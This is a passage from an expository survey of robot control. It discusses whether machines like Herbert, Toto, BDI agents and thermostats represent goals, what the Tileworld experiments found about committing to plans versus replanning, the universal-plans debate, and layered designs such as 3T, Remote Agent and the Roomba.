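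Müller is right that the labels prove nothing. If a programmer renamed the stored goal CANS as X7 throughout the program, the can-collecting robot would behave exactly as before. But replacing CANS with a different goal would change what the robot does. How much else the programmer would have to alter depends on how the machine is built, whatever its parts are called. One can study this without settling whether the goal means anything to the robot.

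A system can also have central control without represented goals, or the reverse. Maes's network had goals with adjustable strengths but no central program to choose among them. A single program that looked up the action for every situation in a table would have central control, but the table need not mention any goal. Müller's account therefore accurately describes what Toto and Herbert have in common, but doesn't explain why a user could redirect Toto and not Herbert.

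### McFarland's distinctions

David McFarland, an animal behavior researcher, doubted that his field needed the concept of a goal at all. He took the most skeptical position in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), a debate among three scientists and three philosophers, including Dennett. The philosopher Alan Montefiore replied that nobody could explain the meaningful use of language without such concepts. That may be true of people, but it doesn't address McFarland's doubt about simpler creatures.

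McFarland's terms are still useful for robots. *Guilty Robots* (2009), a blog post about his later book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, summarizes his distinction between three kinds of system. A *goal-achieving* system can change its behavior when it reaches the goal, such as by stopping. Squirt, which moved in a spiral until it was in the dark, fits this description. A *goal-seeking* system, such as the float valve in a cistern, works towards a goal that its designer had in mind but that nothing within the system represents. In a *goal-directed* system, a representation of the goal guides the behavior. McFarland also discussed *stigmergy*, in which a system's behavior changes its surroundings and that change directly produces its next behavior. Herbert's arm, which began to search when the wheels stopped, worked in much this way, except that part of the "surroundings" was the robot's own body.

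*On representation, goals and cognition* (1995), which McFarland wrote with Peter Lanz, adds that a goal can look different to the agent, the designer and a naive observer. This partly explains why writers on the subject talk past one another. Dennett's stance concerns the observer's view. Rosenschein and Kaelbling wrote the goal into a specification that only the designer needed. A BDI agent keeps its goal in a store that its own program reads.

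Lanz and McFarland also hold that a representation requires a user, a system that accesses the information and does something with it. Toto is a hard case because no separate program read its map. If a user has to be a separate reader, Toto had no represented destination. But the activity that spread from the chosen landmark determined which way the robot steered, and it would have steered differently if the activity had started elsewhere. It seems arbitrary to deny that Toto used this information just because the parts that stored it also did the computing.

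### Five tests for a represented goal

Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, defines a goal as a single representation that determines both how an agent selects its behavior and what would satisfy it. An engineer can turn this definition into questions about a particular machine and the internal state that seems most likely to be its goal.

1. Can a user change the goal by changing that one state?
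2. Does the machine keep pursuing the goal when it cannot sense the target?
3. Does it register success?
4. Does the same state lead to different actions as the machine's information changes?
5. If someone alters the state, does the behavior change in the way that the state's new content predicts?

No single test is enough. One of Braitenberg's carts, fitted with a switch that crosses and uncrosses its wires, would pass the first test. But the switch only selects between two fixed circuits, and neither circuit represents being close to the lamp or far from it.

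The second test matters because a machine cannot always sense what it needs to know. Vera and Simon report a study by Jill Larkin in which 70 of 100 errors people made while brewing coffee occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. A robot that relied entirely on its sensors would have the same trouble. But passing this test often requires a memory of facts about the world as well as a goal, so a machine with a represented goal can still fail it.

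A system can register success or failure incorrectly. *The Road to Wanting*, an online essay, describes a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67 degrees Fahrenheit. If the setting is higher, the thermostat will keep the heater running however hot the room gets. It can't predict what the heater should do, so it can't detect that anything is wrong.

The fifth test excludes states that affect behavior without standing for an outcome. Damaging almost any part of a robot will change what it does. A destination register is different because writing "office2" into it should take the robot to office2.

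Answers marked D in the table below are documented by a published account or, for the thermostat, by ordinary use. Answers marked I are inferred from the machine's design.

| Machine and likeliest goal state | 1. One change | 2. Target out of sight | 3. Success | 4. Different actions | 5. Content predicts behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: dial setting | Yes (D) | No, a stuck sensor defeats it (D) | Yes, if the sensor works (D) | Only on and off (D) | Yes (D) |
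| Herbert: gap between the fingers | Only between searching and going home (D) | Yes for home (D); not for a lost can (I) | In part, since a grasp changes its route (D) | Yes, turns differ from door to door (D) | No (I) |
| Allen's explore layer: stored heading | Yes (I) | Yes, by odometry (I) | Yes, by odometry (I) | Yes, it corrects for detours (D) | Yes (I) |
| Toto: most active place on the map | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (I) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) |
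| BDI agent: stored goal | Yes, if the plan library covers the new goal (I) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes, within the plan library (I) |

Connell did not let the robot Herbert keep any internal record for longer than three seconds, but the can held its fingers apart all the way home, so the position of the hand served as a memory that it was carrying one. Brooks reports one final demonstration in which Herbert found a can, picked it up and returned with it, although it was unreliable overall.

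Herbert fails the fifth test because the gap between its fingers indicates that it is currently holding something but doesn't represent the kitchen. The location of home is implicit in the whole set of rules about doors, which an engineer would have to rewrite to make Herbert deliver cans elsewhere. Nothing in the robot represents the goal of collecting cans either. Brooks's claim that a robot can act with apparent purpose without representing a goal is therefore correct about Herbert.

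The explore layer of Allen, Brooks's first robot, did have a goal. Brooks wrote that this layer would select a goal and then proceed to it while the lower layers avoided obstacles. His point was that it used the same kind of machinery as the layers below, with no central program. Most of Allen's entries are inferences because no published account describes anyone tampering with the heading. A simple experiment would be to add 90 degrees to the stored heading halfway through a run and see whether the robot turned 90 degrees and then corrected for detours to keep its new course.

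The BDI row applies only to agents that store their goals. A can-collecting program that generated its objectives from its beliefs would fail the first and fifth tests for the goal of collecting cans, although it could still pass them for a stored subgoal such as being in office2. The thermostat passes both tests with a single dial. A machine therefore needs fairly little to have a represented goal, and the school it comes from is a poor guide to whether it has one.

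### Three disturbances on the can errand

The tests are easier to compare when something goes wrong during a job. Suppose Herbert and the BDI robot described earlier are both collecting cans. A person hands each robot a can, takes one away, or decides she wants bottles instead.

| Disturbance | Herbert | BDI robot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hands over a can | Grips it and retracts its arm (D), then follows its rules for going home (I) | Makes no use of it unless the library has a plan for this event (I) |
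| Someone takes the can from the desk | Finds nothing to grip and goes back to wandering (I) | Deletes its belief about the can and selects a plan for another one (I) |
| The order changes to bottles | Continues to collect cans until an engineer changes its behaviors (I) | Collects bottles if the library has plans for them, and otherwise does nothing (I) |

Herbert handles the offered can better than the BDI robot does because its grasp doesn't depend on whether it has been looking for a can. For the same reason, Herbert would presumably carry off a full can that somebody had asked it to hold for a moment. The BDI robot could tell the two cases apart if its designer gave it a belief about whether the can was empty, but it would need a suitable sensor.

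When a can disappears from a desk, both robots recover, and a stored goal gives the BDI robot no obvious advantage. The BDI robot may even do worse if somebody takes the can out of its hand on the way to the basket. Unless a sensor or a plan checks the hand, its database will still record that it is holding the can, and it will finish the trip empty-handed. Herbert's rules depend on the current reading from its fingers, so it will return to searching at once if the sensor can distinguish an empty hand from a full one. The BDI robot has the right goal, but its belief is outdated, as Shakey's was when someone moved the box.

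Of the three changes, only the change to bottles tests retargeting, and it separates the robots most clearly. Müller reports Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's complaint, in their standard AI textbook, that the task of a robot built in Brooks's way is difficult to change. In Herbert, the can is implicit in the shape the laser is used to detect, and perhaps in the way the hand grips, whereas a user can replace the BDI robot's stored goal.

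Connell could have made Herbert easier to redirect by adding a second shape detector, for bottles, and a switch to select which detector steered the wheels. If the same hand could grip both cans and bottles, flipping the switch would turn Herbert from a can collector into a bottle collector without changing its other behaviors. Each setting would correspond to a different thing for the robot to bring home, so Herbert would have a represented goal of about the same kind as a thermostat's. It would still have no central program, map or plan.

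## When keeping to a plan beats deciding again

Even with a switch for choosing between cans and bottles, Herbert would keep no record of what it had decided to do next, whereas a BDI agent stores its decisions as intentions. Bratman argued for intentions partly because they save an agent from deliberating again. The best-known tests of that claim are the Tileworld experiments.

### A grid of tiles and holes

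*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot that moves about a grid, avoiding obstacles and earning points by pushing tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear unpredictably while the robot is planning and moving. The experimenter sets how fast this happens and the robot's policy for dividing its time between thinking and acting. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend largely on the surroundings.

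Tileworld doesn't resemble any real job. Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that its designers gave up realism, at least in the short run, to gain enough control for systematic experiments. By adjusting a few settings, experimenters can make Tileworld change twice as fast while keeping everything else the same, which they couldn't do in a real office.

### What replanning costs

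Suppose a robot is six moves from a hole. Each move takes one time step. Planning takes four steps, and the robot stands still while it plans. If it plans once, it arrives after 4 + 6 = 10 steps. If it makes a new plan before every move, it arrives after 6 × (4 + 1) = 30 steps. If the hole disappears after 20 steps, only the robot that plans once reaches it in time.

A robot can also replan occasionally, rather than never or before every move. If it is *n* moves away and makes *m* plans, each taking *p* steps, it arrives after *n* + *mp* steps.

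| Moves between plans | Plans made | Arrival if a plan costs 4 steps | Arrival if planning is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 6 |

The robot that replans every second move still reaches its target in time, and it has two chances to switch targets on the way. When planning takes no time, replanning doesn't delay the robot. If a hole worth twice as many points opens nearby, a robot that replans before every move can switch to it, while one that planned once will continue to its original target.

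The penalty for replanning would be smaller if the robot could walk and plan at the same time, or if it made rougher plans. If a plan took only one step to compute, a robot that replanned before every move would arrive after 12 steps, well within the 20.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured this trade-off in a simplified Tileworld. They scored each agent by its *effectiveness*, the points it collected divided by the points it could in principle have collected. They varied how much time the agent had for planning and how fast the world changed relative to the agent, a ratio that later papers call *dynamism*.

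They also varied how committed the agent was to its plan. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. "Bold" and "cautious" describe how often the agent replans here, but in the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues they described how an agent treats a single conflicting option.

Unconditional commitment did better than constant replanning when the world changed slowly, but its score fell quickly as the world sped up. Georgeff and colleagues later presented these results as evidence against both conventional software and classical decision theory. Their graph can mislead a reader who knows the 1991 paper, because the line marked "bold" shows an agent that replans at crucial times. They describe the fully committed agent only in the text.

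In *GROVE*, a thesis on how BDI agents revise their intentions, Leask reports experiments in which agents that immediately dropped impossible intentions outperformed blindly committed ones in most cases. The most effective policy was to carry on with an intention and reconsider it only after certain changes in the world.

Suppose the robot in the example above plans for four steps and makes one move, and then the hole it is heading for disappears at step 5. A blindly committed robot makes the remaining five moves, finds no hole at step 10, plans again and sets off at step 14. A robot that reacts to the disappearance starts planning immediately and sets off at step 9.

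The right choice is less clear when a nearer hole appears. Suppose the original hole is still five moves away, and another of equal value opens two moves away. If making a new plan takes four steps, reaching the new hole takes 4 + 2 = 6 steps, so the robot should carry on. If planning took one step, reaching the new hole would take three steps, and the robot should switch. If only the next hole matters, the robot should switch only when the planning time plus the distance to the new hole is less than the remaining distance to the original.

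On an open grid, a robot can make that comparison almost instantly. With walls in the way, it might have to plan a route to the new hole to find out how far away it is, and then the check would save nothing. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, proposes a general rule: an agent should reopen a decision when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with little or no computation. In Tileworld, the robot could use the number of points a hole is worth. It would sometimes stop to think about a valuable hole that it could not reach, but it would not have to compute a route to every new hole.

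### Pollack's larger test

Pollack suspected that the original Tileworld gave an agent too little to think about. The agent's only kind of goal was to fill a hole, and a hole earned the same points however the agent filled it. In the enlarged version, the agent also had to buy fuel and could build stockpiles of tiles. It earned more for tiles whose shape matched the hole, and it could carry several tiles at once, though a heavier load burned fuel faster.

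In the main experiment, Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and the agent took one tick to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed always interrupted its actions to weigh any change it noticed.

More committed agents tended to score higher, though past a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed was modest, at most about 0.11 in normalized score. It was statistically significant at every rate of change from 3 to 50, but not at the slowest rate, 1, or the fastest, 60.

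The advantage first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world more options come up, so an agent that ignores most of them saves more time. But the agent also finishes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more each time it ignores a good opportunity. In the slowest world there was usually time to consider everything, and in the fastest both agents failed at nearly all their tasks.

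Pollack presents the results as replicating Kinny and Georgeff's, and both found that commitment can help. But in fast-changing worlds, unconditional commitment did badly in Kinny and Georgeff's 1991 experiments, while commitment never became a disadvantage in Pollack's. One likely reason is that Pollack's agents had the 1988 design's filter override, which let important options through. Another is that the richer world made each round of deliberation take longer.

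### An agent that chooses when to reconsider

In all these experiments, the designer fixed the agent's policy in advance. That is a problem if nobody knows how fast the agent's surroundings will change. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) lets the agent decide at each moment whether to deliberate or act. It adapts a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as another action, which has a benefit but takes time. The agent deliberates if it expects to gain more from doing so than from its next planned move.

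In their Tileworld there are no tiles, and the agent scores by visiting holes. When it deliberates, it picks the nearest hole. Their *adaptive* agent does not know where or when new holes appear, but it knows how often they do. It keeps moving towards its chosen hole as long as

distance to chosen hole < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes

where the expected number covers the time since the agent last deliberated. In the middle of a grid 20 squares across, with diagonal moves allowed, the average distance is about 6.7 moves. If the agent expects that one new hole has appeared, it will deliberate only if its target is 7 or more moves away. If it expects three, it will deliberate if the target is 3 or more moves away.

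The formula probably exaggerates what the agent would gain by looking again. If three holes are placed at random, the nearest is on average about 4.6 moves from the middle of the grid, but the formula gives 2.2. This error is harmless if planning takes no time, but otherwise it wastes time.

Schut and Wooldridge compared the adaptive agent with a bold one, which never replanned partway through a plan, and a cautious one, which replanned before every action. They varied planning time (0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps) and dynamism (from 1 to 80), and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps each.

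When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored highest at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but the cautious one did better once dynamism passed about 28. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 ticks, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks. If these are ticks of the world's clock, then at a dynamism of 28 an average hole lasts for about 21 of the agent's moves, and a new one appears about every five moves.

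The bold agent surprisingly does better than the cautious one in slow worlds even when planning takes no time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it is best to stick to a plan when little is likely to change. One possible cause is that the agents always choose the nearest hole. Suppose an agent is five moves from an old hole that will last another eight steps, when a new hole opens four moves away in the opposite direction and will last 30. The cautious agent turns round and reaches the new hole at step 4, but the old one is then nine moves away and will close before the agent gets there. The bold agent reaches the old hole at step 5 and the new one at step 14, so it scores twice. Commitment helps here because it makes up for a shortsighted way of choosing, not because it saves computation.

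When planning took four steps, the cautious agent lost the most effectiveness, as the worked example would lead us to expect. The adaptive agent was only about as effective as the bold one, though it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count this in the adaptive agent's favor, but moves don't affect the score, so making fewer is an advantage only for a robot that has to save its battery.

They also found that the adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer. They explain that more can happen during a longer planning period, which makes replanning early more attractive. But the formula they used in Tileworld leaves out the time that planning takes, although their general theory includes it. A longer planning period raises the expected number of new holes, so an agent following the formula deliberates sooner. The result follows from the formula they chose, and doesn't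 establish that agents should reconsider more often when reconsidering takes longer.

The adaptive agent also needs accurate information about how often holes appear, and that rate must stay constant. A later version, described by Leask, uses a policy computed in advance with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. Computing such a policy can be impractically hard, but the agent can then apply it with little computation. Agents with these policies were more effective than the earlier adaptive ones, and their level of commitment varied less, but they made more moves and had higher costs overall.

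### How far the results reach

In these experiments, the case for a stored plan is strongest when deliberation is slow and the world changes at a moderate rate. Faster computers weaken that case for simple tasks. Pollack and Ringuette accepted that an agent may not need a separate filter if its deliberation is very simple. Cariani agrees, but argues that many ordinary plans are too open-ended for computing power alone to settle, such as when to change the subject in a conversation or how to finish a half-written script.

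The agents also had few alternatives to committing to a plan. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, a survey by Schut and Wooldridge from the same year, describes a method that divides the available time among decision procedures whose answers improve the longer they run. An agent using it could think briefly and often, like the robot with the one-step plans. Comparing bold agents with cautious ones with a fixed planning time doesn't show how well that would work.

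Tileworld also made it unusually easy to notice a change. Paul Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, quotes Steve Hanks's objection to two experiments with Tileworld agents. The agents were given perfect information about the world, had at most four basic actions, and pursued goals that were all alike and hardly interfered with one another. Hanks thought researchers still had to argue that such results would carry over to more realistic agents. Policies that react to events depend heavily on being given this information. An office robot can drop its plan when a can disappears only if a camera is pointing at the can, and somebody has to decide how often the robot should look.

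The bold, cautious and adaptive agents all selected a hole, stored it as a target and planned a route to it. They differed in how long they kept the plan, so these results don't compare a BDI agent with a subsumption robot. The cautious agent did badly when it had to repeat a slow computation before each move. Brooks's robots responded afresh many times a second without doing that computation, so the cautious agent's poor scores don't count against them.

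The cautious agent with free planning is a closer match. On an open grid, a simple reactive robot that always headed for the nearest hole it could sense would make nearly the same moves without storing a target. If so, Schut and Wooldridge's results suggest that the robot would beat a bold planner in worlds that change quickly and lose in worlds that change slowly. A subsumption robot can also persist without a plan, as Allen did when it kept a random heading for about ten seconds.

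A direct test would put such a robot on the same grid as a BDI agent and limit how far both could see. Only the BDI agent could then keep heading for a hole that had gone out of sight, but it would sometimes make the trip for nothing because the hole had closed in the meantime. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*, study a similar problem with a simulated forager. Each day it has to get from its home to food, although the food and the barriers may have moved overnight and it is unsure of its own location. Under those conditions, an agent has to consider how far to trust its memory as well as how often to replan.

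## How far robots get without stored goals, and what builders adopted

A robot that relies entirely on its sensors cannot keep heading for a hole it no longer sees, or act on anything else that is absent, in the future or too abstract to detect. Brooks thought such matters played little part in intelligent activity. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) questioned whether 97 percent of human activity could do without concepts. Kirsh took having a concept to mean being able to combine it with others. A creature with the concept "red" can think of apples or paint as red, including apples it isn't looking at.

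### Tasks that outrun the senses

Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, first conceded that some tasks can be done without thinking ahead. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a corner that fits, try a piece and look again, because a correct placement never spoils a later one. Kirsh calls this kind of activity *situation-determined*. It works when the creature can perceive enough cues from where it is and no move that looks right leads to a dead end later.

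He then listed five kinds of activity that fail to meet these conditions.

| Activity | Example | What the senses leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with other agents | Playing against an opponent | What the other will do next |
| Preparing for distant events | Taking precautions | The event itself |
| Taking an objective view | Following a new recipe or a piece of advice | How instructions written for anyone apply here |
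| Solving problems | Making room in a refrigerator for a pot | The result of arrangements not yet tried |
| Creating something | Conversation, music, mime | Any stimulus that settles what comes next |

Making tea takes both kinds of control. A machine of Brooks's type might pour and stir. But somebody also has to provide enough water, cups and biscuits for the number of guests, and arrange the tray, allowing for what still has to go on it and the route to the parlor.

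Much of this list supports memory and prediction directly, but stored goals only indirectly. The number of guests in the next room, for example, is a fact about the world rather than a goal. Some of the prediction is also unnecessary, because an animal can set off for its den when the light fades without representing the coming night. Kirsh accepts that a creature can prepare for the future this way, as long as the present contains a reliable sign of what is coming. The method fails when the same present situation can lead to several futures that call for different actions.

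Kirsh described a "refrigerator model" of desire, in which a hungry robot opens the door, looks in, and chooses what to take based on the contents and the strength of its various needs. He objected that this model cannot explain why someone would pass up a dismal breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch. A person also weighs taste, comfort and diet, and Kirsh thought that a creature with many such desires would have to represent them in order to reason about them.

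Tyrrell's simulated animal balanced many needs without any deliberation, which is evidence against the idea that having many desires requires it. A meal voucher is a harder case, because it is worth having only for a meal that isn't there. Whether a robot needs stored goals may therefore depend less on how many things it wants than on whether those things are present.

Kirsh also discusses failure, using the example of a radio repairer. When the standard fixes don't work, the repairer has to reason about what is wrong inside the radio. The same symptom can have different causes that need different repairs, so a list of responses to symptoms is not always enough. A robot that can respond to failure only by falling back on a simpler behavior would have the same difficulty.

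The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave the objection its best-known name in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994). They called a problem *representation-hungry* if it involves things that are absent, nonexistent or merely possible, or if it requires an agent to treat things the same way when they have no common appearance. Herbert had little need to do the latter, because soda cans have much the same shape. A robot asked to pack up a departing colleague's belongings would have more difficulty, because a laser can't detect that her mug, coat and stapler belong to the same person.

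Some philosophers still think the argument proves too little. An absent thing often leaves traces, and a shopper can buy what is missing from the kitchen by reading a list in her hand. The list is a representation, as a defender of representation will point out, but it is outside the shopper. A represented goal has to be internal, so if outside records count, a machine could pursue an absent outcome without one.

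### A response for every situation

A robot can also avoid predicting while it runs if all the prediction is done beforehand. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a program should build the robot's reactions automatically. Unlike users of STRIPS, Schoppers supplied only a goal, with no initial state, and had the planner work out what to do in each situation the robot might meet on the way. The surroundings then determine which part of this *universal plan* the robot carries out. If somebody undoes the robot's work, the plan already includes a response to the new situation.

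The difficulty is the number of situations. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight, and thirty give about a billion. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), turned this into a proof about the size of the circuit a robot would need. Suppose that there are *n* yes-or-no sensors and that the circuit has only to decide whether to act. There are 2ⁿ situations, each with two possible answers, and so

2^(2ⁿ) different plans.

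Now count the circuits with *g* gates. Each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types, and each input can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. With one more connection for the output, there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits.

Each circuit carries out at most one plan. If there are fewer circuits of a given size than plans, some plans need a bigger circuit. Setting the number of circuits equal to the number of plans gives roughly the number of gates a typical plan requires.

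| Sensors | Situations | Gates for a typical plan, about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 20 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 15 billion |

Ginsberg estimated that circuit size grows on the order of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of sensors. His formulas give somewhat smaller circuits, but adding ten sensors still multiplies the size by about 500 or more, and a household robot would need far more than forty sensors.

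A typical plan here means one picked at random from all possible plans, most of which are nonsensical. The compiled can collector described earlier needed only three conditions and a few gates. Adding 27 sensors for the weather and the color of the carpet would create a billion possible situations but require no more gates, because none of the new readings affects what the robot should do.

Ginsberg knew that a particular plan might be compact, but he thought Schoppers had to show that useful plans usually are. He doubted it because of one of Schoppers's own examples, in which a robot stacks blocks while a baby keeps moving them. A simple reaction plan puts the displaced block back each time, but the sensible response depends on a great many facts. A person would soon try carrying both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom, and might first consider whose baby it was.

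His other example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form a single stack in 9!, or 362,880, orders, and there are many more situations if some blocks are outside the stack. Nils Nilsson had found a universal plan for the job, but only by assuming sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move next.

### What Blockhead stored

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also prove vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image's pixels needs an exponentially large circuit too. Vision works because images have structure. To show that stacking blocks also has structure, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies whichever stack of blocks is farthest to the right. Its central circuit has 152 gates, and he ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which have about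 10⁵⁶ possible orders.

The circuit can be so small because it receives information about only a few points in the image, which the visual system tracks with *markers*. The visual system reports whether each marker is over a block, the table or empty space, what label is on the block, and whether two markers coincide.

| Marker | What it keeps track of |
|---|---|
| Square | The block in the model stack that Blockhead is copying now |
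| Downward triangle | A spare block with the same label |
| Upward triangle | The top of any pile on that spare block |
| Hexagon | The top of the copy |
| Cross | The table |

Blockhead first moves the square to the bottom block of the model, which might be, for example, an *e*. The visual system finds another *e* and puts the downward triangle on it, then moves the upward triangle to the top of that pile. If the two triangles are in different places, the program moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the spare *e* is clear, Blockhead puts it on the copy and moves the square up one block in the model. The job is finished when the square is over empty space.

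The circuit never needs to distinguish one arrangement of junk from another. Chapman argued that a planner with a database of facts about every block makes the problem hard by recording distinctions that don't affect the next action.

The 152 gates are less impressive than they look because they don't include the visual system, which finds a block with a given label in a single operation. That system read the blocks' positions from the simulation's own data. Ginsberg could compare it to Nilsson's convenient sensors, although Chapman's visual operations would serve for other tasks and Nilsson's sensors were useful only for this one. Blockhead is not a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition, because the positions of its markers are a form of memory that lets it respond differently to the same scene at different times.

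Whether Blockhead has a represented goal depends on which goal one means. The word it has to build is spelled out in the model stack, not in the program, and a user can change the job by rearranging those blocks. If somebody covered the model halfway through, Blockhead could not continue, whereas a program with the word in memory could finish. The model stack, like the shopper's list, is a representation kept outside the agent that uses it.

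The square marker is a better candidate, because it indicates which block the copy needs next, the program uses it to choose actions, and moving it to a *k* would make Blockhead look for a *k*. So Blockhead represents a subgoal but stores no record of the whole. This becomes a problem if Ginsberg's baby takes a block from the middle of the copy. No step in Chapman's routine compares the finished part of the copy with the model, so the square would continue upwards and Blockhead would presumably stop with a letter missing.

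Ginsberg, Schoppers and Chapman disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that designers could plan in advance for every reasonably likely event. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, said universal plans use more storage to save time, and called both extremes of that trade-off undesirable. Chapman agreed that people often need plans, which they use flexibly, as a cook uses a recipe. They still disagreed about what a robot should do when none of its prepared responses fits the situation. Ginsberg wanted it to stop and think. Chapman expected a classical planner joined to a reactive system to have the worst features of both, because the planner would still need too much computation and the reactive part would still be too shortsighted.

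### Reliable robots that did only one thing

Many builders joined them anyway, and Gat explains why. In 1989 a group finished Tooth, a robot about 30 centimeters long with two processors that each had some 2,000 bytes of memory. It looked for styrofoam coffee cups, gripped them and carried them to a light bulb. An outdoor robot called Rocky III did something similar a year later. Both ran dozens of trials without failing, while Herbert, which had a harder job, never became dependable.

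The two robots had layers, but each higher layer gave input or advice to the one below it, whereas Brooks's higher layers overrode the signals of lower ones. Gat cites Hartley, a builder who found that upper layers in a subsumption robot interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning everything. Hartley also found that letting behaviors communicate through the world often failed, because very similar situations could call for different actions depending on what the robot was doing.

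Tooth and Rocky III therefore show that a robot can reliably run a simple fetching errand without a central planner. But giving either robot a different job required rewriting its control program. Around 1990, three groups arrived at similar solutions. They kept fast reactive control at the bottom, put a slow planner at the top, and connected the two with a *sequencer*, a program that selects which reactive behaviors to run.

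Gat sorts the three layers by what they store. The bottom layer stores as little as possible, and anything it stores should expire quickly so that a mistaken reading can't affect the robot for long. The sequencer keeps a record of what has happened, and the planner makes predictions. The bottom layer must also detect its own failures. Designers can't guarantee that a gripper will never miss, but they can have the controller report a miss so that the sequencer can try something else.

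Several of these robots used James Firby's system of *reactive action packages*, or RAPs, as their sequencer. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) gives an example for a robot that has to attach itself to a spacecraft.

| Part of the package | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Attach at a site, which the caller names |
| Success condition | The robot is docked at that site |
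| Method if the hull is magnetic | Approach the site, then attach by magnet and wait for docking |
| Method if it is not | Approach the site, then attach by gripper and wait for docking |

The success condition is a represented goal. Changing the site it names sends the robot somewhere else, and the condition determines when the task is over. The package resembles a plan in the Procedural Reasoning System, and Gat groups the two languages together. A lower-level skill, such as closing the gripper on contact, contains no statement of its goal, although its designer knew what it was for. It runs while the sequencer keeps it switched on.

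Bonasso and colleagues describe an architecture called 3T, for its three tiers. Its planner might break the job of replacing a camera on a space station into going to the site, attaching, unloading the camera and detaching. It finds a package for each step by comparing the step's intended effect with the success conditions in the library. When the sensors indicate that the robot has reached the site, the sequencer records this, the first package ends, and the planner moves on to the second. In Gat's own system, ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in charge and calls on the planner for advice when necessary.

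Two of the robots Bonasso and colleagues describe worked without the planner. One, at NASA's Johnson Space Center, searched a laboratory for people in shirts of a given color and tried to recognize their faces. It recorded where it had looked and could run for thirty or forty minutes. When the team flashed the color and then hid it, the robot would stop, investigate and resume its search. The other, Chip, at the University of Chicago, picked up litter and put it in a bin. Over many trials it collected hundreds of pieces and ran for hours without difficulty.

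Chip did a similar job to Herbert's far more dependably. Its packages had success conditions, and a separate module tracked which parts of the floor were clean and which pieces of trash Chip had seen but not dealt with. The comparison is better evidence that a robot can have stored goals without a planner than that stored goals made Chip more dependable. Chip also had better vision and newer computers, and its list of trash is a memory of the world rather than a goal.

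### A spacecraft and a vacuum cleaner

The most ambitious early test of a planner above a sequencer was Remote Agent, a program that controlled NASA's probe Deep Space 1 for parts of several days in May 1999. Engineers on the ground sent it goals, such as periods of engine thrust and pictures for navigation, instead of the usual timed list of commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and an executive carried it out. A third part, Livingstone, used a model of the spacecraft's components to work out which fault would best explain the sensor readings.

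Livingstone did what Kirsh's radio repairer does. The team simulated several faults, including an electronics unit that stopped responding, a sensor that gave false readings and a thruster stuck shut. Remote Agent reactivated the unit, disregarded the sensor and switched to a way of steering that did not need the thruster. A system with a fixed response to each symptom would have had trouble telling a broken component from a broken sensor, because both produce unexpected readings. However, the engineers had chosen these faults in advance, so the test is weaker evidence of how Remote Agent would handle faults nobody had anticipated.

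On the second day, the executive unexpectedly failed to turn off the engine because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. The team stopped the experiment and completed its remaining objectives in a shorter run a few days later. The program had the right goal and a valid plan, but a timing error in ordinary code kept it from carrying out the plan. Even so, layered designs became normal in this field. *European Robotic Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller*, a document from the European space-robotics project ERGO, reports that most autonomous space systems have used three layers.

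The best-selling robot of the period was the Roomba vacuum cleaner, introduced in 2002 by iRobot, the company Brooks had founded with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. The first models spiraled outwards, followed walls, and crossed the room in straight lines until they bumped into something and turned. They had no map and stored no representation of a clean floor as a goal.

Vacuuming suits this method for the reasons that Kirsh gave for jigsaws. Going over a spot twice does no harm, no move spoils a later one, and the robot can detect a wall by touching it. But the method is slow. If the robot's passes fall at random and cover each spot *k* times on average, they miss a share e^(−k) of the floor. That is 37 percent after an average of one pass, 5 percent after three, and below 1 percent after five. A robot with a perfect map could finish in one pass. Many owners were out of the house and didn't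 mind the extra time.

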